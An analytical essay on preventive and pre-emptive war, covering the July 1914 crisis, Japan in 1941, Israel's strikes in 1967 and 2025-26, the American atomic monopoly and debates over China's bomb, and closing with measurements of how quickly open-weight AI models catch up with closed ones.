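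Russia's ministers met on 24 and 25 July and agreed to stand by Serbia. On the night of the 25th the army began secret measures, short of mobilisation, that would let it mobilise faster later. France began its own preliminary measures the same day. German intelligence received its first reports of the Russian measures on the morning of the 26th and was sure of them by the afternoon of the 27th.

On 28 July Austria declared war on Serbia, partly to forestall any attempt at mediation. Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria the next day. Moltke's memorandum *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke 1914) reached Bethmann on the 29th. In it, Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse every day while its opponents prepared at their leisure, and predicted a war that would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades.

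On 29 July Russia ordered partial mobilisation, and Jagow told the Russians that Germany would have to mobilise in reply. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain would probably fight if the war spread to France, and offered to secure satisfaction for Austria through mediation. Bethmann then changed course. At three in the morning on the 30th he telegraphed Vienna, urging it to accept a negotiated settlement and saying that Germany would not let Austria drag it into a world war while ignoring its advice.

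Historians disagree about what moved him. Trachtenberg thinks it was the news that Russia had begun to mobilise, which showed that Russia was not bluffing. Van Evera thinks it was the discovery that Britain would probably not stay neutral, so that Germany could no longer expect the war it had hoped for. The two reports arrived within hours of each other.

Russian ministers did not know of the change. On 30 July Krivoshein and General Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, pressed Sazonov for mobilisation against Germany too. Yanushkevich feared losing the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword". Sazonov persuaded the Tsar, and the order went out at six that evening. In Berlin, Moltke was urging the Austrians to mobilise against Russia, arguing that "every hour of delay" made things worse, on the same day that Bethmann was pressing them to negotiate.

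Reliable news of the Russian order reached Berlin at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July. By one o'clock the government had ordered preliminary mobilisation, and it then sent ultimatums to Russia and France. Grey offered that day to leave France and Russia to their fate if they refused a reasonable German proposal. Luigi Albertini, a historian of the war's origins, thought this offer skilful but about a week too late.

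Germany and France both ordered full mobilisation on 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia. That afternoon, the German ambassador in London misunderstood Grey and reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. According to HistoryNet, the Kaiser was overjoyed and told Moltke that they could now march the whole army east. Moltke, badly shaken, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The Germans soon learned of the mistake, and their troops entered Luxembourg.

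Germany demanded free passage through Belgium on 2 August. Belgium refused, and on 3 August Germany declared war on France. German troops crossed the Belgian frontier on 4 August, and Britain, which had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, went to war that night. Jagow explained that day that Germany had to act as fast as possible, before Russia could finish mobilising. The attack on Liège took longer than planned but opened the railways in time for the main advance.

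In the terms used for the strait, Russia's mobilisation was pre-emptive, because its leaders thought a German attack was coming and wanted to be ready for it. Germany's invasion of Belgium and France was closer to a preventive attack, because Moltke wanted to strike before he lost a head start that would last only weeks. He would have wanted to do so even if he had been certain that Russia would stay behind its border for a month.

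### A mistaken faith in attack

All these calculations assumed that a small lead in men or time would bring large gains on the battlefield. Machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing rifles had made attacks very deadly for attackers, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. Yet every continental power adopted an offensive plan, in what Van Evera calls a "cult of the offensive".

Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, used a flawed calculation to argue that better weapons help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch ignored that the defenders lie behind cover while the attackers cross open ground, where they now face ten times as many bullets.

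Van Evera argues that this belief made every other danger worse. Germany would have feared Russia's growth less if its generals had trusted their defences to stop a larger army. Russia could have mobilised against Austria alone, because a few days' delay on the German front would have done it little harm. Germany could have returned to the plan of Moltke's uncle, chief of the general staff until 1888, to defend in the west and make only limited attacks in the east. Van Evera thinks the war might then have stayed in Eastern Europe. The political scientist Jack Snyder traced the offensive plans to biases in the French, German and Russian general staffs. The political science website Good Authority likewise concludes that each continental power would have done better on the defensive.

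German planners' expectations before the war weaken this account. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Prewar general staff studies concluded that surrounding and destroying the French army was impossible. In May 1914, when the Austrian chief of staff asked what he would do if the attack in the west failed, Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could. Keir Lieber, in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), argues from such evidence that Germany's leaders knew the war would probably be long and bloody and chose it anyway to dominate Europe.

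Others in Berlin were more hopeful. The Bavarian ambassador reported that the general staff expected to beat France in four weeks, and the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. Trachtenberg also cites the historian Stig Förster, who was struck by how little Germany had prepared for the long war that Moltke foresaw. It had made few economic preparations and had not agreed with Austria on how to share the fighting in the east. Moltke asked the Austrians only at the last minute to send their main force against Russia, and they refused.

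Lieber's evidence weakens the claim that Germans went to war because they thought winning would be easy. It does less to weaken the claim that they exaggerated the danger of waiting. A general can expect a grim war and still believe that he has a poor chance of winning if he attacks and none if he defends. Moltke seems to have thought roughly this. But German troops in the west held trench lines against larger armies from 1914 to 1917, which suggests that a defensive war was far less hopeless than he believed.

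### Whether the timetable took over

Many accounts describe leaders who tried to stop the move to war but could not. Barbara Tuchman wrote of the pull of military schedules, and A. J. P. Taylor called the conflict "war by timetable". Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) uses 1914 to show how a military system that rewards haste can turn a crisis into a war that nobody planned. Because armies relied on railways and reservists, each side had to move early in case the other was already moving.

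Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short the negotiations but rejects the idea that it took the politicians by surprise. Bethmann had explained a week earlier that if Russia mobilised, Germany could hardly go on talking because it would have to strike at once. Grey spoke of Germany's "advantage of time". The Russians tried to hide their preparations because they knew how Germany might respond. Each government took steps it knew were dangerous, and the crisis was, in Schelling's own phrase, a "competition in risk taking".

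Military measures also helped start the diplomacy that they later cut off. Until 29 July the Germans thought Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann turned to negotiation when he saw that it was not. The same measures could also convince Germans that Russia was so hostile that it would be better to fight in 1914 than in 1917. Trachtenberg thinks both effects influenced Bethmann that night, and that the outcome could easily have been different.

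Governments also held back militarily when they had a political reason to. Bethmann made the generals wait until Russia had ordered general mobilisation, so that the German public and perhaps the British would see Russia as the aggressor. On 30 July the French government ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometres behind the frontier, largely for the sake of British opinion. Neither government would have done this if it had truly believed that a single day would decide the war.

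Still, the politicians' understanding had limits. Sazonov announced a partial mobilisation before learning that his army had no plan for one, and he wrongly thought Russia could mobilise in secret. Bethmann knew that mobilisation meant war but not that it meant an assault on Liège within days. The plan gave him no way to hold a mobilised army at the border while he negotiated, even if he had wanted to. The timetable ruled out turning back after mobilisation, though it did not force the decision to mobilise.

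### How 1914 could look like a good year to everyone

French leaders were thinking in similar terms. General Castelnau, second in rank in the French army, told the government in late July that France would never find a better strategic occasion. The Russian military attaché in Paris saw "unconcealed joy" among French staff officers. On 6 August President Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation. A peace without victory, he thought, would leave Germany as strong as ever, and France would soon face new threats. Trachtenberg takes this as a sign that Poincaré, like Bethmann, was partly thinking of preventive war.

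This is strange, because if Germany's relative strength was declining, Russia and France should have wanted to wait. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks how all the continental great powers could have seen 1914 as a favourable moment, and concludes that the case shows the limits of bargaining theory. According to the SIWPS summary *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I* (2014), he finds the answer in each power's worries about its allies and domestic politics.

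Both sides worried about their allies. France could be sure of Russian help in a war over Serbia, but perhaps not in one over a Franco-German quarrel. Germany could likewise be sure of Austrian help in a war over Serbia. A Balkan dispute was therefore a good occasion for war for both camps, even though they agreed that the military balance was shifting towards Russia. Public feeling also mattered in Russia, where the press and much of the elite demanded support for fellow Slavs and the war minister, Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings.

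Levy questioned Snyder's argument in an exchange of letters, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015), and the evidence gives reason for doubt. Sukhomlinov was quietly telling Sazonov how weak the Russian army was. Castelnau privately thought that the French army would be in better shape a year later. Schuker, replying to Trachtenberg, adds that talk of preventive war in France and Russia came mainly from soldiers, who had much less influence there than in Germany. Dale Copeland argues that the French and Russian governments would have preferred peace or a settlement and mobilised because they thought war was days away. On this reading, only Germany had a preventive motive. Poincaré's remark is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view, but he made it after the war had begun, when a settlement might have left France to face an angry neighbour.

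### How much each pressure explains

The slow pressure best explains why Germany accepted the risk in early July, but it does not explain why war came that summer. Moltke had made the same argument in 1912 without success. Levy's general view that the preventive motive is rarely enough alone fits the record well. In 1914, war also required an assassination that brought Austria in, a hope that Britain would stay out, and a chancellor willing to gamble.

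The fast pressure explains why the gamble could not be called off between 30 July and 1 August, when Bethmann and Grey had both begun to look for a way out. Without it, the war might still have come, but they would have had weeks instead of hours to find one. Van Evera calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", though the political scientist Dan Reiter includes it in his very short list of pre-emptive wars. The fear of being late mattered most in St Petersburg, where it tipped the choice from partial to general mobilisation. In Schelling's model, Russia had come to think the chance of a German attack was above the level at which waiting made sense, and it was probably right.

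Faith in the offensive strengthened both pressures by making a few divisions or a few days seem decisive. But its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes, because Germany faced two strong neighbours whether or not its generals believed in the offensive.

Nobody can show whether Bethmann wanted a war with France and Russia or hoped to the end that Austria could fight Serbia alone. Much of the evidence for what he said in July comes from the diary of his assistant Kurt Riezler, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote those pages later. It is also unclear whether Germany would have held back if Russia had mobilised only against Austria. Van Evera believes that Germany decided to attack before it heard of Russia's general mobilisation, which would make the order of 30 July far less important than Trachtenberg thinks.

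The terms of a possible settlement are also unclear. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build Austria a "golden bridge" and find a way to punish Serbia while sparing its sovereignty. The same day he told his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any call for moderation. No government worked out terms that Austria might have accepted and Serbia could have survived, so historians cannot tell whether the two sides could have reached a bargain that August.

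## Later cases in which states struck or held back

In July 1914 Germany had a lead that its generals expected to lose in about three years and a head start that would last for days. Japan in 1941 and Israel in 1967 and 2025 made the same kind of calculation, attacking largely because their leaders expected to be worse off if they waited. After 1945 the United States had a far larger lead than Germany's but never attacked to keep it.

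### Japan in 1941

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July its troops occupied the southern part of French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American oil supplies stopped within days. Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off trade too.

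On 31 July 1941 Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil would last two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour while the government deliberated. The naval balance was also about to worsen for Japan, because Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners put their own navy at roughly 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941, and expected it to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

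Few of the Japanese leaders who chose war expected to conquer the United States. When the emperor asked Admiral Nagano whether he could win a great victory, Nagano said he was not sure of winning at all. The plan was to cripple the American Pacific Fleet, seize the oil of the Indies and fortify a ring of islands around the conquests. The Americans might then decide that breaking through was not worth the losses. On 5 November Prime Minister Tojo defended the plan by arguing that if Japan sat still, it would be a third-class nation within two or three years.

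The Americans were willing to resume trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Japanese leaders feared that if they gave up their conquests and still depended on American oil, they would have to accept whatever Washington demanded next. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, made worse by the army's refusal to give up what it had fought for in China.

On 7 December 1941 about 350 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in two waves. They killed 2,403 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. Japan lost 29 aircraft. But the American carriers were at sea, the attackers left the fuel tanks alone, and six of the battleships later returned to service. Japan took the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies early in 1942. By June it had lost four carriers at Midway, and American submarines then sank so many tankers that by 1945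 hardly any oil was reaching Japan. The attack initially succeeded, but Japan could not hold its gains once American shipyards had caught up.

The embargo shows why sanctions may fail to restrain a rival. Japan's naval position had been declining over years, but the embargo left the navy counting its remaining fuel by the hour. Japan's ambitions predated the embargo and had already taken its army into China, but the embargo largely explains why the Pacific war began in 1941.

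### Israel in 1967

On 14 May 1967 Egypt began moving troops into the Sinai desert, on Israel's border. President Nasser then expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. By early June Egypt had about 100,000 soldiers and more than 900 tanks in Sinai.

Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and the government had called them up. In a country of under three million people, this took drivers, farmers and factory workers from their jobs, and the army took many trucks as well. Israel's economy could bear this for weeks but not for many months, yet sending the reservists home would leave the border weakly defended. Egypt had a large standing army and could keep its troops in the desert for much longer.

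Israel's air force also had a plan that depended on surprise. Its pilots had practiced for years how to catch Egyptian aircraft on the ground just after the dawn patrols landed. Egypt's aircraft had no concrete shelters, so the side that struck first could expect an enormous advantage. The plan would achieve much less if Egypt dispersed its aircraft, and nothing if Egyptian bombers reached Israel's few airfields first.

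On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel sent out almost all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft, keeping twelve fighters back for air defence. The attacking aircraft destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft in about three hours. By nightfall Egypt, Jordan and Syria had together lost about 400 aircraft, and Israel had lost 19. Within six days Israel had captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights.

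Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, calls Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt a classic pre-emptive attack, made against troops massing for "an obvious attack". The evidence is less clear. Egyptian commanders had planned an air strike for 27 May, but Nasser cancelled it after warnings from Washington and Moscow. American intelligence judged that Egypt's deployment was defensive and that Israel would win quickly even if Egypt struck first. Menachem Begin, a member of the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982, "We must be honest with ourselves. We decided to attack him."

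Israeli leaders had real reason to fear an attack, and they expected their chances to worsen with each week of mobilisation. These two motives add together in Schelling's model, so it may be impossible to say which one was decisive.

Israel still holds the Golan Heights and most of the West Bank, which it captured in 1967, and it exchanged Sinai for a peace treaty with Egypt. But the damage to Egypt's air force was temporary. The Soviet Union replaced the aircraft, Egypt built shelters for them, and in October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked. Prime Minister Golda Meir knew several hours beforehand that the attack was coming, but she refused her generals' request to strike first because she feared that Israel would lose American help if it seemed to have started the war.

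### Israel and Iran in 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, after Iran had fired missiles at Israel, Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence. Israel had already badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such attacks. In November, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, wrote that Iran was "more exposed than ever to strikes on its nuclear facilities." In December, Syria's government, which was friendly to Iran, fell. Iran was likely to replace its radars and rebuild its missile forces, so the exposure would not last.

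Iran's nuclear work gave Israel another deadline. In May 2025 international inspectors estimated that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Enriched further, it would have been enough for nine or ten bombs. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Netanyahu said Iran could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months, and the army said Iran was approaching the point of no return.

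American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. This was compatible with Netanyahu's statement, which was about how soon Iran could have a bomb, not whether it had decided to make one. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may attack a rival that could soon have a bomb if it fears that it would not detect the decision to build one in time. American and Iranian negotiators were also due to meet on 15 June, and an agreement would have made an Israeli attack much harder to justify in Washington.

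The war lasted twelve days. Israel killed much of Iran's senior military command and more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and its aircraft flew over Tehran almost unopposed. On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment plants. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel.

An early assessment by American military intelligence found that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Bas and Coe had written that, in general, an attacker may have to strike again if a limited attack only delays a programme.

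On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave both preventive and pre-emptive reasons. His preventive argument was that within a year or eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against its nuclear programme. His pre-emptive argument was that Israel had been about to attack, that Iran would have responded by hitting American forces, and that the United States would have suffered more casualties if it had waited. The danger in that second argument came from an ally's decision to strike while it had the chance. Iran fired at Israel and at the Gulf states that hosted American bases, and almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April halted most of the fighting.

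### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and had many more than the Soviet Union for many years afterward. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official American figures, and CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives estimates of the Soviet ones.

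| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

Calls to use this lead began almost at once, and Silverstone collects many of them. Months after the Second World War ended, intelligence officers serving the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet industry and science progressed far enough to support an eventual attack on the United States, or even a defence against an American one. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before it had made much progress. The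 philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against the bomb, argued that a war before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons would do far less harm than one afterwards.

The mathematician John von Neumann reached the same conclusion through game theory. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) writes that von Neumann saw the confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does. Schelling's model of surprise attack becomes a prisoner's dilemma if h, the value of a successful surprise attack, is greater than 1, the value of peace. Von Neumann's case for striking immediately therefore assumed that a successful attack was worth more than peace. Field thinks game theory failed here because people are not purely selfish. A simpler explanation is that American presidents did not think a successful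 nuclear attack would be better than peace.

The Soviet test of August 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 made preventive war an urgent question in the United States. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson favoured it in private, and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for it in a speech in Boston in August 1950. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter that, if ordered, he could destroy Russia's five atomic "nests" in a week, and he lost his post. President Truman said that preventive wars were the weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries.

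His government had already rejected the idea in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950. The paper projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, enough for a surprise attack that might be decisive. It compared four policies: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the western hemisphere, going to war soon, and building up American and allied strength much faster.

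NSC 68 argued that American bombs would do terrible damage but probably would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. A surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive", and would leave so much bitterness, especially in an occupied Western Europe, that a decent peace would be hard to build. The paper therefore rejected preventive attack but allowed a pre-emptive one, against a Soviet attack already on its way or about to be delivered.

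NSC-68 recommended prolonging the American advantage rather than using it or letting it lapse. If the United States and its allies rearmed quickly, they could push the dangerous date of 1954 further into the future. This proved feasible. The American nuclear stockpile grew almost sixfold between 1950 and 1954, and the Soviet one stayed below the forecast, at about 150 bombs.

President Eisenhower was less hostile to the idea than Truman. In the 1953 letter in which he worried that the cost of staying ahead might drive the country to war, he also asked whether duty to future generations would then require starting one "at the most propitious moment". When Churchill said that perhaps the West should act before the Russians had as many bombs as the Americans, Eisenhower replied, by Churchill's account, that this should be considered. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether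 the country should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had never raised the question as a joke.

By August he was telling reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war. At the end of 1954 he signed a policy paper, NSC 5440, that rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke one.

### Why the Americans held back

Advocates of preventive war in the late 1940s wanted an attack that the United States could not have carried out. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, told Truman that no bomb was ready for immediate use. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the defence secretary and the head of the air force asked Truman to consider a war plan that called for about 100 atomic bombs. According to Silverstone, the United States had 50 bombs at the time and 32 aircraft to carry them. In May 1949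 a committee of officers reported that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The shortage cannot explain why the United States held back after 1950. By then it had almost 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union had about five bombs, and could reach America only by sending bombers without enough fuel to return or by smuggling a bomb into a harbour. The earlier shortage was also partly a result of policy. Silverstone points out that Truman never ordered a crash programme to build a force for preventive war and put a good deal of effort into international control of atomic weapons. Bas and Coe's explanation, that he thought the Soviet bomb was still years away, helps account for this.

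The threat to Western Europe lasted longer. Stalin had no way to punish the United States at home in 1950, but his army could take Paris. An American attack might have destroyed the Soviet atomic programme but lost the countries the Americans most wanted to protect. The Soviet army therefore served as a crude second-strike capability without nuclear weapons. To make any gain last, the United States would also have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt.

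Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) finds that fear of losing the nuclear lead was common at the top of the American government and affected its behavior in crises. In late 1950, when China entered the Korean War, American leaders thought they were not ready for a general war and avoided widening the fighting. Once rearmament had strengthened their position, they took more risks. In May 1953 Eisenhower and his advisers approved plans to use nuclear weapons against China if the armistice talks failed.

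Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that a larger arsenal made a difference to the Americans, which it should not have done if moral objection alone had held them back. The change of president in January 1953 complicates the comparison. The evidence also suggests that the lead was not wasted in the sense its critics meant, because American leaders used it to back threats, much as the holder of the radar flaw might threaten its neighbour without bombing it.

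*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, considers moral and political objections the most important explanation for why the United States held back. Public opposition was certainly strong. In August 1954, 76 per cent of Americans disagreed with going to war while the United States still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 13 per cent agreed. Two months later, 64 per cent thought a major war with Russia was bound to come sooner or later. Most Americans therefore shared the belief that persuaded Moltke in 1914, that war was inevitable, but rejected his conclusion that it was better to fight early.

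Silverstone is more cautious about the moral explanation. Before 1949 the United States lacked the means to strike, so nobody had to choose between principle and a realistic plan. Eisenhower's recorded reasons for not striking in 1954 were practical: the Soviet Union could by then kill millions of Americans in reply, he could not imagine governing what remained of the world, and he saw no way to get Congress to declare war in secret. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did object on principle, writing that no man should take it on himself to decide that killing tens of millions would benefit mankind.

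Democracies can also overcome the objection. In October 2002, 77 per cent of the US Senate and 69 per cent of the House voted to authorise force against Iraq, although, according to Silverstone, most supporters of war accepted that the threat from Iraq's weapons programmes was not immediate. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in the 1990s.

No single reason explains why the United States held back throughout the decade. The Americans had too few bombs until about 1949. Over the next few years they were still rearming, Europe was exposed, and Truman firmly opposed striking first. By 1954 the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities. The most dangerous year may have been 1952 or 1953, when the American arsenal was large and the Soviet reply would have been fairly small. The moral objection probably mattered most then, because the practical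 ones were weakest.

### The debate over China's bomb

Ten years later the United States considered striking a much easier target, China's nuclear program. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace how his government responded.

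Kennedy first hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. In May 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested private talks on the subject to the Soviet ambassador, who was not interested. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry according to which a White House meeting on the nuclear test ban on 21 June touched on an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear facilities. In July Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest, and that China would become more restrained once it had them.

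The Americans then looked at acting alone. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese sites with conventional bombs. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach such remote places without being shot down, and he did not want another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. The two governments set up a group to study the idea. The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking at nuclear weapons instead.

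Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had been studying how much the United States would lose if it did nothing. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could hit China but China could not hit the United States, and that China would have to avoid provoking an attack on its small force. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), Johnson expected the same problems as before, such as border probes and support for revolutionary wars, and thought that "present policies require no change". The National Security Archive adds that he recognised the bomb's value to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory.

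Johnson argued that the American chance of prevailing in a crisis would hardly fall, so there was no need for a war. In the terms of the bargaining models, p2 would be almost as high as p1. He also pointed out that striking without Soviet support would be very damaging politically.

The argument did not persuade everyone. In April 1964 Johnson's superior, Walt Rostow, sent Bundy a paper on possible strikes, under a memo titled *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Rostow 1964). According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a possible strike. But by late summer President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviet government still would not help. In September the president's advisers agreed that they would rather let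 China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Time's *Red China Start of the Chain* reported that Secretary of State Dean Rusk, when asked why the United States had not destroyed the bomb first, said the government had considered this and decided against it. The magazine thought such an attack would have meant war with China, and perhaps with Russia.

China's first nuclear test also showed how little American planners had known about its program. American intelligence had assumed that China would use plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium. In 1963 the United States had tried to send a spy plane over Baotou to see whether a suspected plutonium reactor there was running. The Baotou plant processed uranium, and the plutonium reactor was under construction at Jiuquan. A raid based on the 1963 intelligence might have started a war and missed the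 most important targets.

### How often states use their windows

Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, counted wars that began because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. He found three among the 67 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. He thinks leaders are usually reluctant to strike first because it makes them look like the aggressor, at home and to possible allies. Meir's choice in 1973 fits this explanation, and so does Bethmann's wait for Russia to mobilise.

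Lebow (1984), in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*, asked whether states attack when they hold an advantage that will fade over years, and mostly found that they do not. Germany, for example, did not attack France in 1905, although it had a better chance of winning then than in 1914. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examines 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars and classifies about 23 of them, or 29 per cent, as pre-emptive or preventive. The share ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the rules for classifying motives. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945.

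Much of the gap comes from counting preventive wars as well. Japan's 1941 attack belongs on a combined list but not on Reiter's. The range also shows how hard motives are to classify, since most attackers have several and nearly all claim self-defence.

None of these counts gives the chance that a government with a fading advantage will attack. Finding that would require knowing how many such governments there have been, including those that stayed at peace. If only twelve crises since 1816 had given either side a strong reason to strike first, three pre-emptive wars would mean that one such crisis in four ended in pre-emptive war. If there had been 300 such crises, the rate would be one in a hundred. Reiter's finding that three of 67 wars were pre-emptive is consistent with either rate.

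A count of wars also leaves out crises that ended in a concession. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba that would soon be ready to fire. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them before the missiles were ready. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the crisis ended when Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The pressure of the closing window was intense and changed what both governments did, but the crisis does not appear in any list of wars. If states often make concessions to a rival that is about to strike, as the bargaining models predict, these lists will make closing windows look less dangerous than they are.

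Counts of wars also leave out smaller strikes, because scholars commonly count a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 killed far fewer. Israel struck before Iraq fuelled the reactor, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radiation. The attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 and the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges do not count either. Even the twelve-day war of 2025 is a borderline case, since Iran reported a little over 1,000 deaths, including civilians. Governments may fairly often act before an opportunity closes, in ways that they hope will not lead to war.

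For the first three or four years of its atomic monopoly, the United States lacked the bombs and aircraft to exploit it, although the monopoly looks like the clearest example of an unused window. Lists of unused windows probably include other cases in which the leading state could not have acted, because historians can see a lead in hindsight more easily than the obstacles to using it.

Secret advantages are the hardest to count. The American bomb and Japan's oil shortage were public knowledge, but a state that found a flaw in its neighbour's radars and chose not to exploit it before the neighbour replaced them would have good reason never to mention the flaw.

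## Which AI advantages could be used before they end

The state that found the radar flaw had six months before its neighbour's new equipment arrived. Leads in artificial intelligence are about as short, since by most measures rivals can match the best AI model on the market within three to ten months. A state must turn such a lead into something its forces can operate before using it in a crisis, and many of the uses that worry nuclear strategists would take years to build.

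### How long AI leads last

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to catch up with closed models, which companies run on their own servers. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

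Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its developers released it a month before. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a lead measured this way shrinks in jumps, and its holder cannot know when the next one will come.

Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the lag on a new task.

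Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the lag in attacking computer systems for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that was the best open-weight model on these tests in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would do against a guarded military network.

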